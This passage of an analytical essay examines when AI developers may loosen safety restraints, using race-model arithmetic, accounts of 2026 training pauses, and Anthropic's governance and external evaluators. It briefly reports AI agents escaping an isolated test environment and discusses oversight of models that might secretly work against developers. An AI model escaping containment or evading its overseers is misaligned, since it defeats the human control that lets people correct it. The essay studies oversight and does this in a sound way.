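A company that loosens a restraint should therefore restore it on a stated date unless someone independent renews the exception, and it should do nothing in the meantime that it cannot reverse. The date is not enough by itself, because if the company publishes a model's weights during a 90-day suspension, it can never recall the copies, even if it obeys the rule again afterward.

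Suppose a developer lets AI agents work in its laboratories without human approval for six months. It passes the test if an outside panel must agree to any extension and the staff who used to approve the agents' work keep their jobs. If it dismisses those staff in the first week, it fails, because nobody will be left to apply the old rule when the six months end.

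## Whether holding back gives up the frontier

The first two tests are whether a less careful rival is close behind and whether a milder change would do. Both depend on how far a developer falls behind by holding back. People could only guess at this until 2026, when several developers stopped work or held back a model, and one developer had to withdraw its models under a government order.

### A model with invented numbers

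Suppose a careful developer and a careless rival are competing to build the first AI system capable of causing a catastrophe. The careful developer gets there first with probability p₁ if it loosens its restraint and p₀ if it keeps it. When it leads, the chance of a catastrophe is s₁ if it has loosened and s₀ if it has not. When the rival leads, the chance is u. Loosening may also speed up the whole field, which leaves everyone less time to make their systems safe and adds d to the risk. The total risk is:

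- if the developer loosens: p₁ × s₁ + (1 − p₁) × u + d
- if it keeps the restraint: p₀ × s₀ + (1 − p₀) × u

In an example with invented numbers, the developer has a 40% chance of leading if it loosens its restraint and a 20% chance if it doesn't. Its own system carries a 5% risk after loosening and a 2% risk otherwise, the rival's carries a 10% risk, and d is zero. The total risk is then 0.4 × 0.05 + 0.6 × 0.10 = 0.080 with loosening and 0.2 × 0.02 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.084 without it, so loosening is slightly safer. But if loosening also speeds up the field enough to add one percentage point of risk, its total rises to 0.090 and keeping the restraint is safer.

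With some algebra, loosening is better only if

d < (p₁ − p₀)(u − s₁) − p₀(s₁ − s₀).

The first product is the benefit of leading more often, and the second is the loss from being less careful when the developer would have led anyway. In the example, the right-hand side is 0.010 − 0.006 = 0.004, so loosening is worse than holding back if d exceeds 0.4 percentage points. The table shows how far each number can move, with the others fixed, before the answer changes.

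| Quantity | In the example | Keeping the restraint is better if it is |
|---|---|---|
| Risk added by speeding up the field (d) | 0 | above 0.4% |
| Risk when the rival leads (u) | 10% | below 8% |
| Risk when the developer leads after loosening (s₁) | 5% | above 6% |
| Chance of leading after loosening (p₁) | 40% | below 32% |
| Chance of leading with the restraint (p₀) | 20% | above 25% |

Nobody knows any of these values that precisely. The value of d decides the example, and it is also the hardest to estimate because it depends on how every other company reacts. Someone who thinks rivals are very dangerous can worry less about d. If u is 30%, loosening is still the better choice with d as high as 4.4%.

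The first test corresponds to the term u − s₁. If the rival is as careful as the developer would be after loosening, this term is zero, and loosening can only raise the risk unless it slows the field down.

The second test can include a third option, in which the developer shortens its safety work instead of abandoning it. If the developer then has a 35% chance of leading, a 3% risk when it leads, and adds half a percentage point of risk by speeding up the field, the total risk is 8.05%. That compares with 9% for dropping the restraint and 8.4% for keeping it whole. So a developer could be right that its rule is too strict and still be wrong to drop it.

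The model leaves out the race to the top. Suppose that by staying competitive the developer persuades its rival to adopt better safeguards, and u falls from 10% to 9%. If d is one percentage point, loosening now gives exactly 0.084, the same as holding back. To justify loosening, the developer's influence would have to lower u by more than this. Only the influence it would lose by falling to second place counts, since Amodei grants that a company has some influence from there too.

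A reader replying to StanislavKrym (2026), in *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks*, used similar odds to defend Anthropic's strategy. The reader argued that stopping alone is a bad bet if things have about an 80% chance of going right when Anthropic moves quickly, but only 60% when anyone else does. In the model, s₁ is then 20%, u is 40% and p₀ is zero. With p₁ still at 40%, loosening is the better choice unless d exceeds eight points. This reasoning applies to a company that leaves the race altogether. A company that only slows down may still lead, so the answer again depends on p₀.

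### What the race models prove

So far each developer's level of care has been fixed, but real developers decide how careful to be while watching each other. *Racing to the Precipice* (2016), by Stuart Armstrong, Nick Bostrom and Carl Shulman, is the classic model of that decision. Each team has some skill at building AI and chooses a level of safety between 0 and 1. Safety slows a team down, so the team with the highest skill minus safety wins. The winner's system works safely with a probability equal to its chosen safety level, and otherwise everyone suffers a disaster. The teams also feel some enmity toward each other, e. When e is 0, a team values a rival's safe success as much as its own, and when e is 1, it considers a rival's safe success no better than a disaster.

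Suppose two teams know each other's skill, and one is ahead by a margin Δ. The leader would like to be as safe as it can without being overtaken:

1. If the leader chooses safety s, the second team can overtake it by choosing a level just below s − Δ. That is also its chance of succeeding safely.
2. If the second team stays behind, the leader succeeds with probability s, and the second team values that success at 1 − e.
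3. The second team therefore stays behind only if s − Δ is no greater than s(1 − e), which simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e.

The leader's safety is therefore its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1. With a lead of 0.1 and enmity of 0.5, the system works safely 20% of the time. If enmity drops to 0.2, the figure rises to 50%.

This supports part of the case for loosening, since a leader with a narrow lead can't take many safety precautions without losing it. But the danger comes from a second team that would rather risk everyone's survival than let the leader win. If the teams disliked each other's success less, the leader could take more precautions with the same lead. The paper also shows that adding teams can increase the danger, especially when taking risks matters more than skill. More surprisingly, the danger grows as teams learn more about their own and each other's capabilities.

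In newer models, the race unfolds over time. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026) describes one by Fudenberg and Koh in which two firms choose how fast to advance while sharing the risk of a disaster. When the risk is low, they can go on racing forever, but a high risk rules that out. Hidden capabilities make it harder for the firms to keep to a slower pace, because one that has secretly sped up looks restrained until it releases something. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (2026) represents this as a lag before rivals can observe a firm's internal progress. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* also describes work by Bueno de Mesquita and colleagues, who found that splitting an industry among more firms shifts a fixed pool of resources toward speed.

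The paper's own contribution is to separate three reasons why developers go too fast: they discount the future, they bear only part of the harm they might cause, and they want to win the contest. Only the last is a response to rivals. A developer cannot blame rivals for its haste if it would hurry even without them, because other people bear most of the risk.

*Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* (2025) reaches a gloomier conclusion. In its model, the chance that a system is safe rises with the time τ that developers wait, as 1 − e^(−λτ), where λ is how fast they learn about safety. Fear of being beaten can make them move before they have gained the safety benefit of waiting, and the paper calls the conditions in which this happens the "suicide region". The main version of the model has two identical players, so neither is more careful than the other. When players invest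 differently in safety, preliminary analysis suggests a "Saviour's Trap", in which the safer player gains an additional reason to move first. This is close to Anthropic's position, so the warning in the name reasonably applies to the company.

These results are about idealized players. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (Fernández Domingos and Han, 2026) instead put pairs of people in a simplified race. *Humans Are More Diverse* (2026), in which language models play the same game, describes the rules. In each round, a player chooses Safe and advances 1 step or chooses Unsafe and advances 1.5. The race lasts at least five rounds and nine on average. Over nine rounds, a player who always chose Unsafe would advance 13.5 steps, compared with 9 for one who always chose Safe. Each Unsafe choice raises the chance that the player loses all winnings at the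 end.

Players became less safe when they fell behind. The researchers had also expected the level of risk to matter, but the data did not support this. If companies behave the same way, a careful developer that pulls ahead will make its rivals less careful, and u will rise. An important difference from the real race is that a reckless player in the game ruins only its own prize.

### The stops of 2026

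Anthropic held back its Mythos models from February until June 9, when it released Claude Fable 5, the first model of that class available to the public. Scores from the research organization Epoch AI give a rough idea of how the delay affected Anthropic's position at the frontier.

Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into a single scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index. GPT-5, released in August 2025, scores 150 on it. Epoch calculates that the best score has risen by about 14 points a year since September 2024. At that rate, it rises 1.6 points in six weeks and just under 5 in four months. Epoch re-estimates scores from time to time, so only scores published together are comparable.

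In early February, the best public model scored 156.2. Fable 5 scored 162.5 in June. If Anthropic's February model was already as good as Fable 5, releasing it at once would have given the company a lead of about six points, or more than five months. By June, OpenAI had released a model that scored 161.7, which left a lead of less than one point, well within the margin of error. Anthropic therefore seems to have lost most of its lead by waiting, but stayed at the frontier. If it improved the model during those months, the lead it gave up was smaller.

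On June 12, three days after Fable 5 came out, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models. They returned on July 1, according to Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026). The strongest new model from any other company in those 19 days, according to Epoch's data, was GLM-5.2, from the Chinese company Z.ai. It scored 152, well below both Fable 5 and the model OpenAI had released in April. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 Sol on July 9, and it scored slightly below Fable 5. No company had overtaken Anthropic, but OpenAI had not been free to try either, since Lawfare reports that OpenAI initially limited the release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request. The index also does not show how many customers Anthropic lost.

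OpenAI paused some work twice in the following months. On August 7, it announced that it could not rule out critical cyberattack capabilities in its upcoming model, Astra, and was pausing some work and slowing the model's development (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI slows Astra over critical cyber risk*). OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities*, published on August 18, cited this evidence and a separate security incident involving Hugging Face. Axios reported that day that the company was pausing for two weeks some reinforcement learning, the stage of training in which a model learns from graded attempts.

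By September 1, OpenAI had decided that Astra met the Critical threshold. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* explains that with the right tools the model could find unknown security flaws and exploit them across many well-protected systems, without a person guiding each step. Astra needed stronger safeguards before release. After its release, Lee's *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* ranked it first on the index with 166 points, two ahead of Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1. OpenAI therefore held first place even though it had slowed down for safety. The slowdown also counts somewhat against Karnofsky's prediction that no frontier company would slow down significantly because of a written policy, if two weeks is significant.

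OpenAI's second pause came after its agents again broke out of the isolated environment in which it tested them, according to *OpenAI pauses training a second time after saying its AI agents escaped* (Kahn, 2026). OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models from September 20 to October 1 (*Managing frontier AI risk*, OpenAI, 2026). Three weeks later, *The Epoch Brief* (Mantell and Stewart, 2026) ranked GPT-6 Astra joint first with Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5. Google's Gemini 4 Argon was closer to the frontier than any Gemini model had been since February. GPT-6 Astra already existed when the pause began, so the pause could hardly have hurt it. OpenAI's next model, GPT-6.2 Astra, is better evidence of whether pausing set the company back. It was one of the two models at the top of the index in November, according to *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*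 (Hong, 2026).

The other was Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2, which set a record of 174. Anthropic was therefore at the frontier when it announced on November 30 that it would delay pretraining, the first and largest stage of training, by at least six weeks. *Anthropic's next model slips to January as Amodei seeks a speed limit* (Constantin, 2026) reported that the company had also paused the general release of new frontier models until its misuse classifiers improved, which had delayed some launches. It also reported that Anthropic's 14-day wait before using a new model to help build later ones would apply to any model that advances the frontier, and that the staff moving to safety and security work included several of the company's most senior capabilities leads.

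*Anthropic delays next frontier Claude model pretraining to January* (Rojas, 2026) adds that the company had limited internal use of one frontier model until it could do more testing. But Amodei's footnotes show that smaller-scale research continued, which would let Anthropic make up "some (but far from all)" of the delay.

That exception matters a great deal. In *Reacting to Dario's "We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2"*, Lifland (2026) estimates that the pretraining delay puts off dangerous capabilities by a median of only two or three days, though he thinks the true figure is slightly higher. His group, the AI Futures Project, models how quickly AI could take over AI research. He expects the 14-day wait to have a larger effect, delaying the full automation of AI research by about two weeks and the automation of nearly all white-collar work by about four, if Anthropic kept it up throughout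 the period when AI is rapidly improving AI.

If he is roughly right, Anthropic lost little ground from the November delay, partly because it held back so little. In the model, p₀ stays close to p₁, which favors keeping such a restraint, but the safety benefit comes only from what Anthropic does with the extra weeks. Using them to better secure the AI model's weights could help a lot, even if the delay gains only days.

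Outsiders cannot easily tell how real the pause is, either. Another reader of StanislavKrym's post asked whether Anthropic had finished pretraining one set of models and would spend the six weeks on later stages of training, as it would have done anyway. Someone else replied that an employee would probably expose a sham pause after such a public statement.

Anthropic's shares rose 7%, so investors did not punish the delay. An earlier scenario, *Anthropic's pause is the most expensive alarm*, imagined a pause costing the company perhaps $2 billion of its value a day, or $84 billion over six weeks. But in that scenario Anthropic's safety researchers had found that their main arguments for a model's safety no longer held, whereas in November Anthropic told investors that nothing had gone wrong. The share price is therefore poor evidence of what would happen in the case the old duty to pause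 was written for.

### How close the companies are

Companies seem able to take these pauses and stay at the frontier, partly because the leaders are so close together that each is used to being briefly behind. In March 2026, Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* (2026) found Anthropic, xAI, Google and OpenAI within 22 rating points of each other on a leaderboard where people vote between two models' answers. At a 22-point gap, voters prefer the higher-rated model about 53% of the time.

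Leads are also short. According to Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026), OpenAI's GPT-4 topped the index for about a year from March 2023, but by July 2026 no later model had led for much more than three months. Between September 2024 and June 2026, 13 models held the top spot: ten from OpenAI, two from Google DeepMind and one, Fable 5, from Anthropic. From May 2025 to May 2026, each new Claude Opus model, the largest that Anthropic sold to the public, scored roughly one to four points below the best model available at its release. At 14 points a year, that gap amounts to one to three and a half months.

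Anthropic was even further behind when it had its best-known success in influencing other developers. When it published the first Responsible Scaling Policy in September 2023, its best model was Claude 2, which scores 119.5, compared with 126.2 for GPT-4. Models of that generation improved by about six points a year, so Anthropic was about a year behind, yet OpenAI and Google DeepMind adopted similar frameworks within months. This is a single case, and a policy document is easy to copy, particularly when governments are asking for one. But it is still some evidence against the claim that a careful company needs to be first for others to follow it.

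The index covers only released models, so it did not reflect Anthropic's lead in the spring, when Mythos existed but the public could not use it. It also combines different skills into one score. Lee notes that when GPT-6 Astra led overall, Fable 5.1 was three points ahead of it on software engineering, which may matter more to a company that uses its own models to do research.

Outside the small group of leaders, the gaps are wider. Epoch AI found that Chinese models have trailed American ones by an average of seven months since 2023, with gaps ranging from four to 14 months. It also estimated that open-weight models, which anyone can download, were about four months behind the best closed ones in early 2026.

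These gaps also matter for d, the risk from speeding everyone up. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* argues that if American companies slowed down, Chinese companies would too, because they would have less advanced algorithms to steal and weaker models to use for distillation (training their own models on another model's outputs). If so, part of any progress Anthropic makes by loosening a restraint reaches the rivals it fears. One of StanislavKrym's readers thinks Anthropic and OpenAI have since made distillation much harder, which would make this effect smaller. Nobody has measured the effect well enough to say whether d is above or below a threshold like 0.4 points.

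### Weeks are not years

The stops in 2026 each lasted between about 11 days and four months. Karnofsky feared that Anthropic's old policy could have led to a pause of years, and the recent record gives little reason to think a developer could stay at the frontier through one that long. In June 2024, Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet led the index with 130 points. If Anthropic had frozen its technology then, two years later it would have been 32 points behind the leader. It would also have been behind gpt-oss-20b, a small model that OpenAI released for anyone to download in August 2025.

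Other developers were slowing down at the same time, so the pauses probably set the companies back less than they would have in an ordinary year. *Pushing or Pacing or Pulling Back From the AI Frontier?* (Siegler, 2026) compared that August to a motor race under a yellow flag, when all drivers slow down and nobody may overtake, though it noted that the AI companies had no formal agreement. On the day Anthropic announced its delay, *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails* (Lotz, 2026) reported that OpenAI's leaders were proposing limits on how far AI should surpass human intelligence. A pause taken while rivals are also cautious shows little about what happens when they are not. But not every developer was cautious. The day before Anthropic's announcement, Google DeepMind had credited AI self-improvement for a leap in its Gemini models.

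A pause may also put a company further behind than it used to. Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reported that Fable 5.2 scored above what the earlier trend predicted. If progress doubles in speed, a six-week pause would put a company more than three points behind instead of 1.6. And if each model speeds up work on the next, a company that falls a little behind may keep falling further behind. None of the stops in 2026 lasted long enough to test this, and Anthropic's next model will not exist until well into 2027.

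### The two tests applied

Anthropic's February 2026 rewrite meets only half of the first test. Its rivals could clearly build equally powerful models soon, but Anthropic did not show that whoever took its place would be substantially more dangerous, and by its own account the situation it described had not yet arisen. On Epoch's figures, OpenAI was the company most likely to lead if Anthropic slowed by a few weeks, followed by Google DeepMind. Both have safety frameworks, and OpenAI has since stopped work twice. Those pauses could be signs of care or, since agents had escaped before the second, of poor safeguards. Anthropic has had incidents too, so this does not clearly show whether it or OpenAI is more dangerous.

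The threat of losing the frontier becomes more convincing as the pause gets longer. After a few weeks, another large American company might lead. After a year, Chinese companies and developers of open-weight models could pass the developer that paused, and outsiders know less about how some of them test their models. A developer facing a pause of that length can much more credibly claim that it is choosing between the risk it creates and a greater one.

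That is also why dropping the general duty to pause fails the second test. If the danger was a pause lasting years, Anthropic could have limited its length, for instance by promising to stop for up to three months whenever its safeguards fell short and then decide whether to continue. On Epoch's trend, three months equals 3.5 points, about as far behind as several Claude models were when they came out in 2025 and 2026. In February, Anthropic did not yet know that it and OpenAI would keep their places through the year's interruptions, but it does now. Its November delay is already half as long as such a promise would require.

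## Who decides, and what is beyond reach

Anthropic dropped its duty to pause when it could have limited it instead. The people who made that choice worked for the company or sat on its board. The third test is whether anyone with nothing to gain could have refused the change. The fourth is whether Anthropic has any rule that would survive even if everyone inside the company wanted to remove it.

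### How Anthropic adopted version 3.0

Karnofsky began pushing for a new policy in February 2025. He worked under the Responsible Scaling Officer, the employee in charge of carrying out the policy. In *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, he calls what followed "a very long and effortful process" and rejects the complaint that Anthropic can revise its commitments at any time. Colleagues argued over whether the new Roadmap would be as effective at getting things done as the threat of a pause had been. People who saw private previews raised many worries about how different audiences would react to the change.

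Under version 2.2, as under the current policy, changes needed the board's approval but only consultation with the Long-Term Benefit Trust. So the directors could have stopped the rewrite, but the trustees could only argue against it. Employees could object, and nobody outside the company had a formal say. In his account, Karnofsky does not say how the directors voted or what the trustees advised.

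Anthropic published the new policy, version 3.0, with an announcement, a Roadmap and its first Risk Report. The changelog describes the much smaller 2024 revision point by point, but has only two sentences on version 3.0 and a link to the announcement. Anthropic also provides marked-up comparisons for versions 2.2, 3.1, 3.2 and 3.3, but not for 3.0. These gaps matter little, because Anthropic stated the main change openly in the announcement, and a marked-up copy of a complete rewrite would be nearly unreadable.

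A year of argument is real scrutiny, similar to what German officials do before they apply to ban a party. But in Germany a court must then approve the ban. Anthropic needed no such approval to adopt version 3.0, so that decision fails the third test.

### The officer, the board and the Trust

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO) approves decisions to train or release models, reviews major contracts, handles reports of violations and interprets the policy where it is unclear. The RSO also helps propose changes to the policy, so the person who enforces a rule can suggest weakening it. Jared Kaplan, one of Anthropic's founders, took the post in October 2024. The current policy leaves the final judgment on a Risk Report to the chief executive and the RSO together. It has no provision for disagreement between them and does not protect the RSO from dismissal.

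The board and the Trust normally receive a Risk Report only after those two have approved it. But they must also approve any report that relies heavily on marginal risk, which means justifying a decision by pointing to rivals. This is the strongest check in the policy, because the trustees can refuse and the chief executive can't overrule them. But Anthropic's own staff write the report, and they could avoid the check by relying less on marginal risk. The check also covers only decisions about models, so Anthropic needed only the Trust's advice when it removed the duty to pause, a change it also justified by pointing to rivals.

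The Trust has more influence through its power to choose directors. Anthropic's *The Long-Term Benefit Trust* says the Trust is designed to keep trustees free of any financial interest in the company. The trustees hold a special class of stock that lets them elect and remove some of the board. According to the Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance's *Anthropic Long-Term Benefit Trust* (2023), the number they elect was to rise from one of the five directors to three, a majority. A director they choose can still vote against their wishes, although they could then remove that director.

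Anthropic's stock market listing in November 2026 left public investors with little control. *Anthropic's IPO reveals who will really control Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that, under the company's October filing, the seven founders would hold 50.1% of the votes on general shareholder matters through a single share, while the Trust would elect most of the board. *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (Mowshowitz, 2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the Trust, which takes control only after enough founders leave. Investors therefore cannot easily force Anthropic to hurry, and the Trust cannot reliably restrain the founders.

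Shareholders have one legal tool because Anthropic is a public benefit corporation, whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. Delaware law lets holders of $2 million of stock in a listed company of this type sue directors who neglect that duty. But the duty leaves directors a lot of discretion, and ABC News' *Anthropic promises to pursue humanity's benefit* (2026) reported that Anthropic's filing gives it "wiggle room". People who bear the risk from its models but own no stock can't bring such a suit.

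### Who may only comment

External reviewers can't block anything. They see a Risk Report within a week of when the board and the Trust do, so the chief executive and the RSO have usually approved it by then. Anthropic asks for their comments within 30 days and hopes to have future reviews finished before the board and the Trust consider a report. It excludes organizations with a financial interest in the company and individual reviewers who are related to, live with or are in a relationship with its staff.

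Reviewers can disagree in public, as METR did in its *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section*, which found that Anthropic's February 2026 Risk Report did not adequately support its conclusion. METR had seen a draft of an internal review and five passages that Anthropic removed from the public version of the report, and had received answers to more than two dozen questions.

In September 2026, Amodei promised to go further by bringing in embedded evaluators, outsiders who work inside the company with roughly an employee's access. Anthropic's *Partnering with Accenture on embedded evaluation* (2026) says they can observe models during training, follow decisions about them, question staff and check whether the company keeps its safety commitments. The consulting firm Accenture was the first partner. In October, Anthropic gave a METR team similar access. Anthropic's *An update on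 independent evaluators* (2026) says it was also working with SecureBio, a biosecurity organization, and holding early talks with Hugging Face. Thomas Wolf, a founder of Hugging Face, later signed the statement calling Anthropic unsafe, so Anthropic is at least not approaching only its supporters.

EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reported that Anthropic cannot veto METR's findings. But it can require METR to remove information in certain sensitive categories, and it decides what belongs in them. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), METR could share its main conclusions freely, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, saying it could help other developers move faster. METR was allowed to disclose this and to describe the redactions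 that mattered to its conclusions. Readers therefore know roughly what evidence is missing but have to trust METR about what that evidence shows.

Anthropic compares embedded evaluators to the examiners whom regulators place inside banks. Both have inside access, but only the bank examiner works for an agency that can order changes. *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that METR is not, because it has too few staff and close social ties to the industry, and because Anthropic can revoke whatever authority METR has.

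METR's record is a partial answer to this. Five days before Anthropic announced that it had met its threshold for automated AI research, METR said publicly that this had plausibly happened already. METR may not have caused the announcement, but Anthropic must have seen METR's findings before publication to redact them. An evaluator that contradicts its host on such an important question is not just decorative. Gyges is still right about authority, since METR could not have stopped anything if Anthropic had ignored it.

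| Who | What they can block | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Responsible Scaling Officer | A model's training or release | An employee with no protection in the policy against dismissal |
| Board | Any change to the policy, and a Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk | Sees other Risk Reports after approval |
| Long-Term Benefit Trust | A Risk Report that relies heavily on marginal risk, and the choice of external reviewers | Only advises on changes to the policy |
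| External reviewers | Nothing | Usually see a report after management has approved it |
| Embedded evaluators | Nothing | Anthropic can require redactions |

### OpenAI's committee

OpenAI's Safety and Security Committee has a broader power to stop a release. In October 2025, OpenAI restructured its business as a public benefit corporation controlled by a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation. The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to oppose this after OpenAI made several commitments. One was that the committee, which is part of the Foundation, could require safety measures, including halting a release. Its chair, the computer scientist Zico Kolter, sits on the Foundation's board but not on the company's. On safety and security questions, the company's directors must consider only its mission, not shareholders' profits.

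This comes closer to passing the third test than Anthropic's ordinary procedure. The committee's power does not depend on which argument management uses, and OpenAI promised that power to public officials who could object if it disappeared. But a release goes ahead unless the committee steps in, whereas a German party stays legal unless judges agree to ban it. The committee is also less financially independent than Anthropic's Trust, because the Foundation received about a quarter of the company's stock in the restructuring.

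Both companies are opening up to outside assessment. Apollo Research's *Principles for Embedded Evaluations* (2026) welcomes this and links to OpenAI's published principles for third-party assessments. But Apollo, which tests models for signs that they are secretly working against their developers, warns that embedded evaluations may achieve little if companies don't give the findings much weight in their decisions.

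### The money

The people who make the final decisions at Anthropic have a lot of money at stake. The founders have pledged to give away 80% of their wealth, which weakens the charge of greed, but they still have a conflict of interest because a founder who wants to fund good causes also benefits from a higher share price. According to Mowshowitz, Anthropic makes self-improving AI the core of its business plan in the October filing and says that without it the company will lose to its rivals. The company's leaders must therefore judge the danger of a technology they have told investors they need.

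Anthropic's suppliers also have a financial interest in continued training. *Anthropic After the IPO* (Zinner, 2026) reports that when Anthropic went public, Broadcom, which provides computing equipment, bought about $1 billion of its stock and Google bought about $10 billion. Both sell to Anthropic and would probably sell less if it stopped training. *Founder control, Trump risk, giant losses* (Hoffman, Gold and Goswami, 2026) reports that the October filing lists $417 billion in future leases for computing and infrastructure. A long pause is very expensive for a company that has to pay for data centers whether or not it uses them.

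However, Anthropic expected to keep about $117 billion from the share sales, which would help it survive a pause. The Irish Times' *After Anthropic’s public debut, will questions be asked about its unique structure?* (2026) predicted that the company would spend its first years on the public market asking investors for patience while it burned billions. Mowshowitz reads the accounts differently and says Anthropic's operations brought in more cash than they used in the first half of 2026. The founders' votes also let them disappoint investors without losing their jobs. Their financial interest is a reason to require someone else's consent, but not evidence that they have acted in bad faith.

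The evaluators also have conflicts of interest. *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* (Stanciuc, 2026) notes that Anthropic pays Accenture for its evaluations, and that Accenture is the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. Each company expects to invest at least $1 billion in evaluation over five years. Anthropic says pooled or government funding would be better, but neither exists yet. Accenture is large enough to survive losing Anthropic as a client, which gives it some independence, but it might still avoid a finding that would upset a major partner.

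Nonprofit reviewers can have conflicts of interest too. Karnofsky worries that Anthropic's employees could become major donors to the organizations most qualified to review the company, and many people in the two groups already know each other socially. A reviewer that published a damaging report might then lower the value of the shares that fund its donations. Anthropic plans to propose by December 15, 2026 how governments could support embedded evaluators. Public funding would help with this conflict, but would not by itself give evaluators any power to refuse.

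### Whether outsiders know enough

A company could reply that outsiders would decide badly because its own staff have watched the model develop, know which tests are misleading, and can act within hours. EconoTimes reported that Irene Solaiman, Hugging Face's policy chief, has said reviewers need expertise in the particular systems they assess. Someone who tests only a model may miss what it can do when other software turns it into an agent.

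Cotra (2026), in *Evidence about risk should be transparent*, argues that it is too early to talk about auditing safety claims, because there are no settled methods for measuring whether a powerful AI system might try to escape human control, and companies rarely make claims precise enough to check. Without a reliable method, company insiders are also guessing, even with better data and more experience, and their financial stake may bias their guesses. Cotra wants companies to make the evidence public so that researchers can develop standards.

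Judges rule on party bans without being experts on extremism. They hear witnesses, read the evidence and decide whether the applicants have proved their case. An outside panel could decide in the same way whether a developer had shown that loosening a particular restraint would reduce the risk. Its members would not need to know how to build a safe model. Embedded evaluators could supply the technical evidence, and people with no stake in the company could vote.

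Anthropic could build this mostly from what it already has, by requiring the Trust's approval for any change that weakens the RSP and giving the trustees a report from METR before they vote. If the trustees had 30 days to decide, the same time external reviewers now have to comment, the delay would be shorter than the six weeks by which Anthropic has postponed its next model. The trustees might still decide badly. The arrangement would also need protection from the founders and employees, who can overrule the Trust.

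### Rules that Anthropic cannot rewrite

Anthropic can change any of its own rules, whereas Germany's eternity clause puts some constitutional principles beyond amendment. The board can amend even the promise to maintain safeguards against chemical and biological weapons. The company's constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, lists "hard constraints" that Claude must never break, such as a ban on helping someone build a weapon capable of mass casualties. Those constraints bind the model, but Anthropic can rewrite them or train a specialized model under different rules.

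A few rules are set by law, so Anthropic cannot change them by a vote. California's SB 53 prohibits large frontier developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models, and it protects employees who report serious dangers. The law also requires a developer to follow its published safety framework, but the developer can change that framework, including the safeguards in it, if it publishes the new version with its reasons.

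### The Pentagon dispute

In the week it dropped the duty to pause, Anthropic refused to drop two other rules, which barred the military from using Claude for mass surveillance of Americans or in fully autonomous weapons, which select and attack targets without a human decision. The Pentagon, which had a contract with Anthropic worth up to $200 million, wanted to use Claude for any lawful purpose. On February 24, the day version 3.0 came out, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth met Amodei and gave him until Friday to agree, but Amodei refused on Thursday.

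On Friday, President Donald Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products. Hegseth said the Pentagon would designate the company a supply-chain risk, a label intended for suppliers that might let an adversary sabotage American systems. That night, OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon. The agreement allowed all lawful uses, although OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said it reflected the same two limits.

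In March, Anthropic sued in two courts, because the government had relied on two laws. On March 26, Judge Rita Lin in San Francisco temporarily blocked Trump's order and the designation under one of the laws, finding that the government had probably punished Anthropic for its public criticism. The government appealed. On April 8, an appeals court in Washington declined to suspend the designation under the other law while it considered the case, and scheduled arguments for May. The rulings let Anthropic keep working with civilian agencies but left it shut out of Pentagon contracts. Both were provisional, and neither settled whether the government had acted lawfully.

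### A core, or the cheapest restraints

One explanation for that week is that Anthropic kept its core commitments and changed a means of serving them. A pause is a way of reducing risk, and Anthropic had come to believe that pausing alone would not reduce it. On this view, spying on a whole population is wrong in itself, even if a competitor is willing to help. This fits Anthropic's behavior well, since the company held to its limits after the president had acted against it and OpenAI had taken its place.

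But Amodei defended the two limits differently. He called mass domestic surveillance incompatible with democratic values, as one would when defending a core principle. He said that today's AI is not reliable enough for fully autonomous weapons, but that such weapons might one day prove critical to national defense. That makes the weapons limit a safety restraint that Anthropic could lift as the technology improves. Unlike the eternity clause, which restricts the state that wrote it, both limits restrict what a customer may do with Claude.

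The other explanation is that Anthropic kept the restraints that hindered it least in the race. Neither limit slows model training, whereas the duty to pause could have stopped it. The contract was worth less than 2% of what Anthropic was then earning in a year. The dispute also won Anthropic admirers, and Claude became the most downloaded free app in Apple's American store that weekend. The RSP changed in a similar way, since Anthropic kept the safeguards it already had but made the most demanding requirement, protection against theft by states, only a recommendation.

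This explanation underrates the danger to Anthropic. Hegseth said military contractors would have to stop doing business with the company, and those contractors include suppliers of its computing power. Anthropic told the court the government's actions could reduce its 2026 revenue by billions of dollars. A company that cared only about the race might well have given in.

The two explanations fit different rules. The surveillance limit looks like part of a real core, since Anthropic refused a powerful customer to keep it, at serious risk to its business, and gave a reason that does not depend on rivals or technical progress. The changes to the RSP fit the second explanation better, since Anthropic gave up the promises most likely to slow it down. Anthropic can still change any limit on its own AI development, so it fails the fourth test for catastrophic risk, the danger that the RSP exists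 to limit.

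## Whether a loosened restraint returns or spreads

Anthropic can change any rule about its own AI development, so it can also restore one it has loosened. To pass the fifth test, it would have had to set a date in advance for restoring the rule and do nothing irreversible in the meantime.

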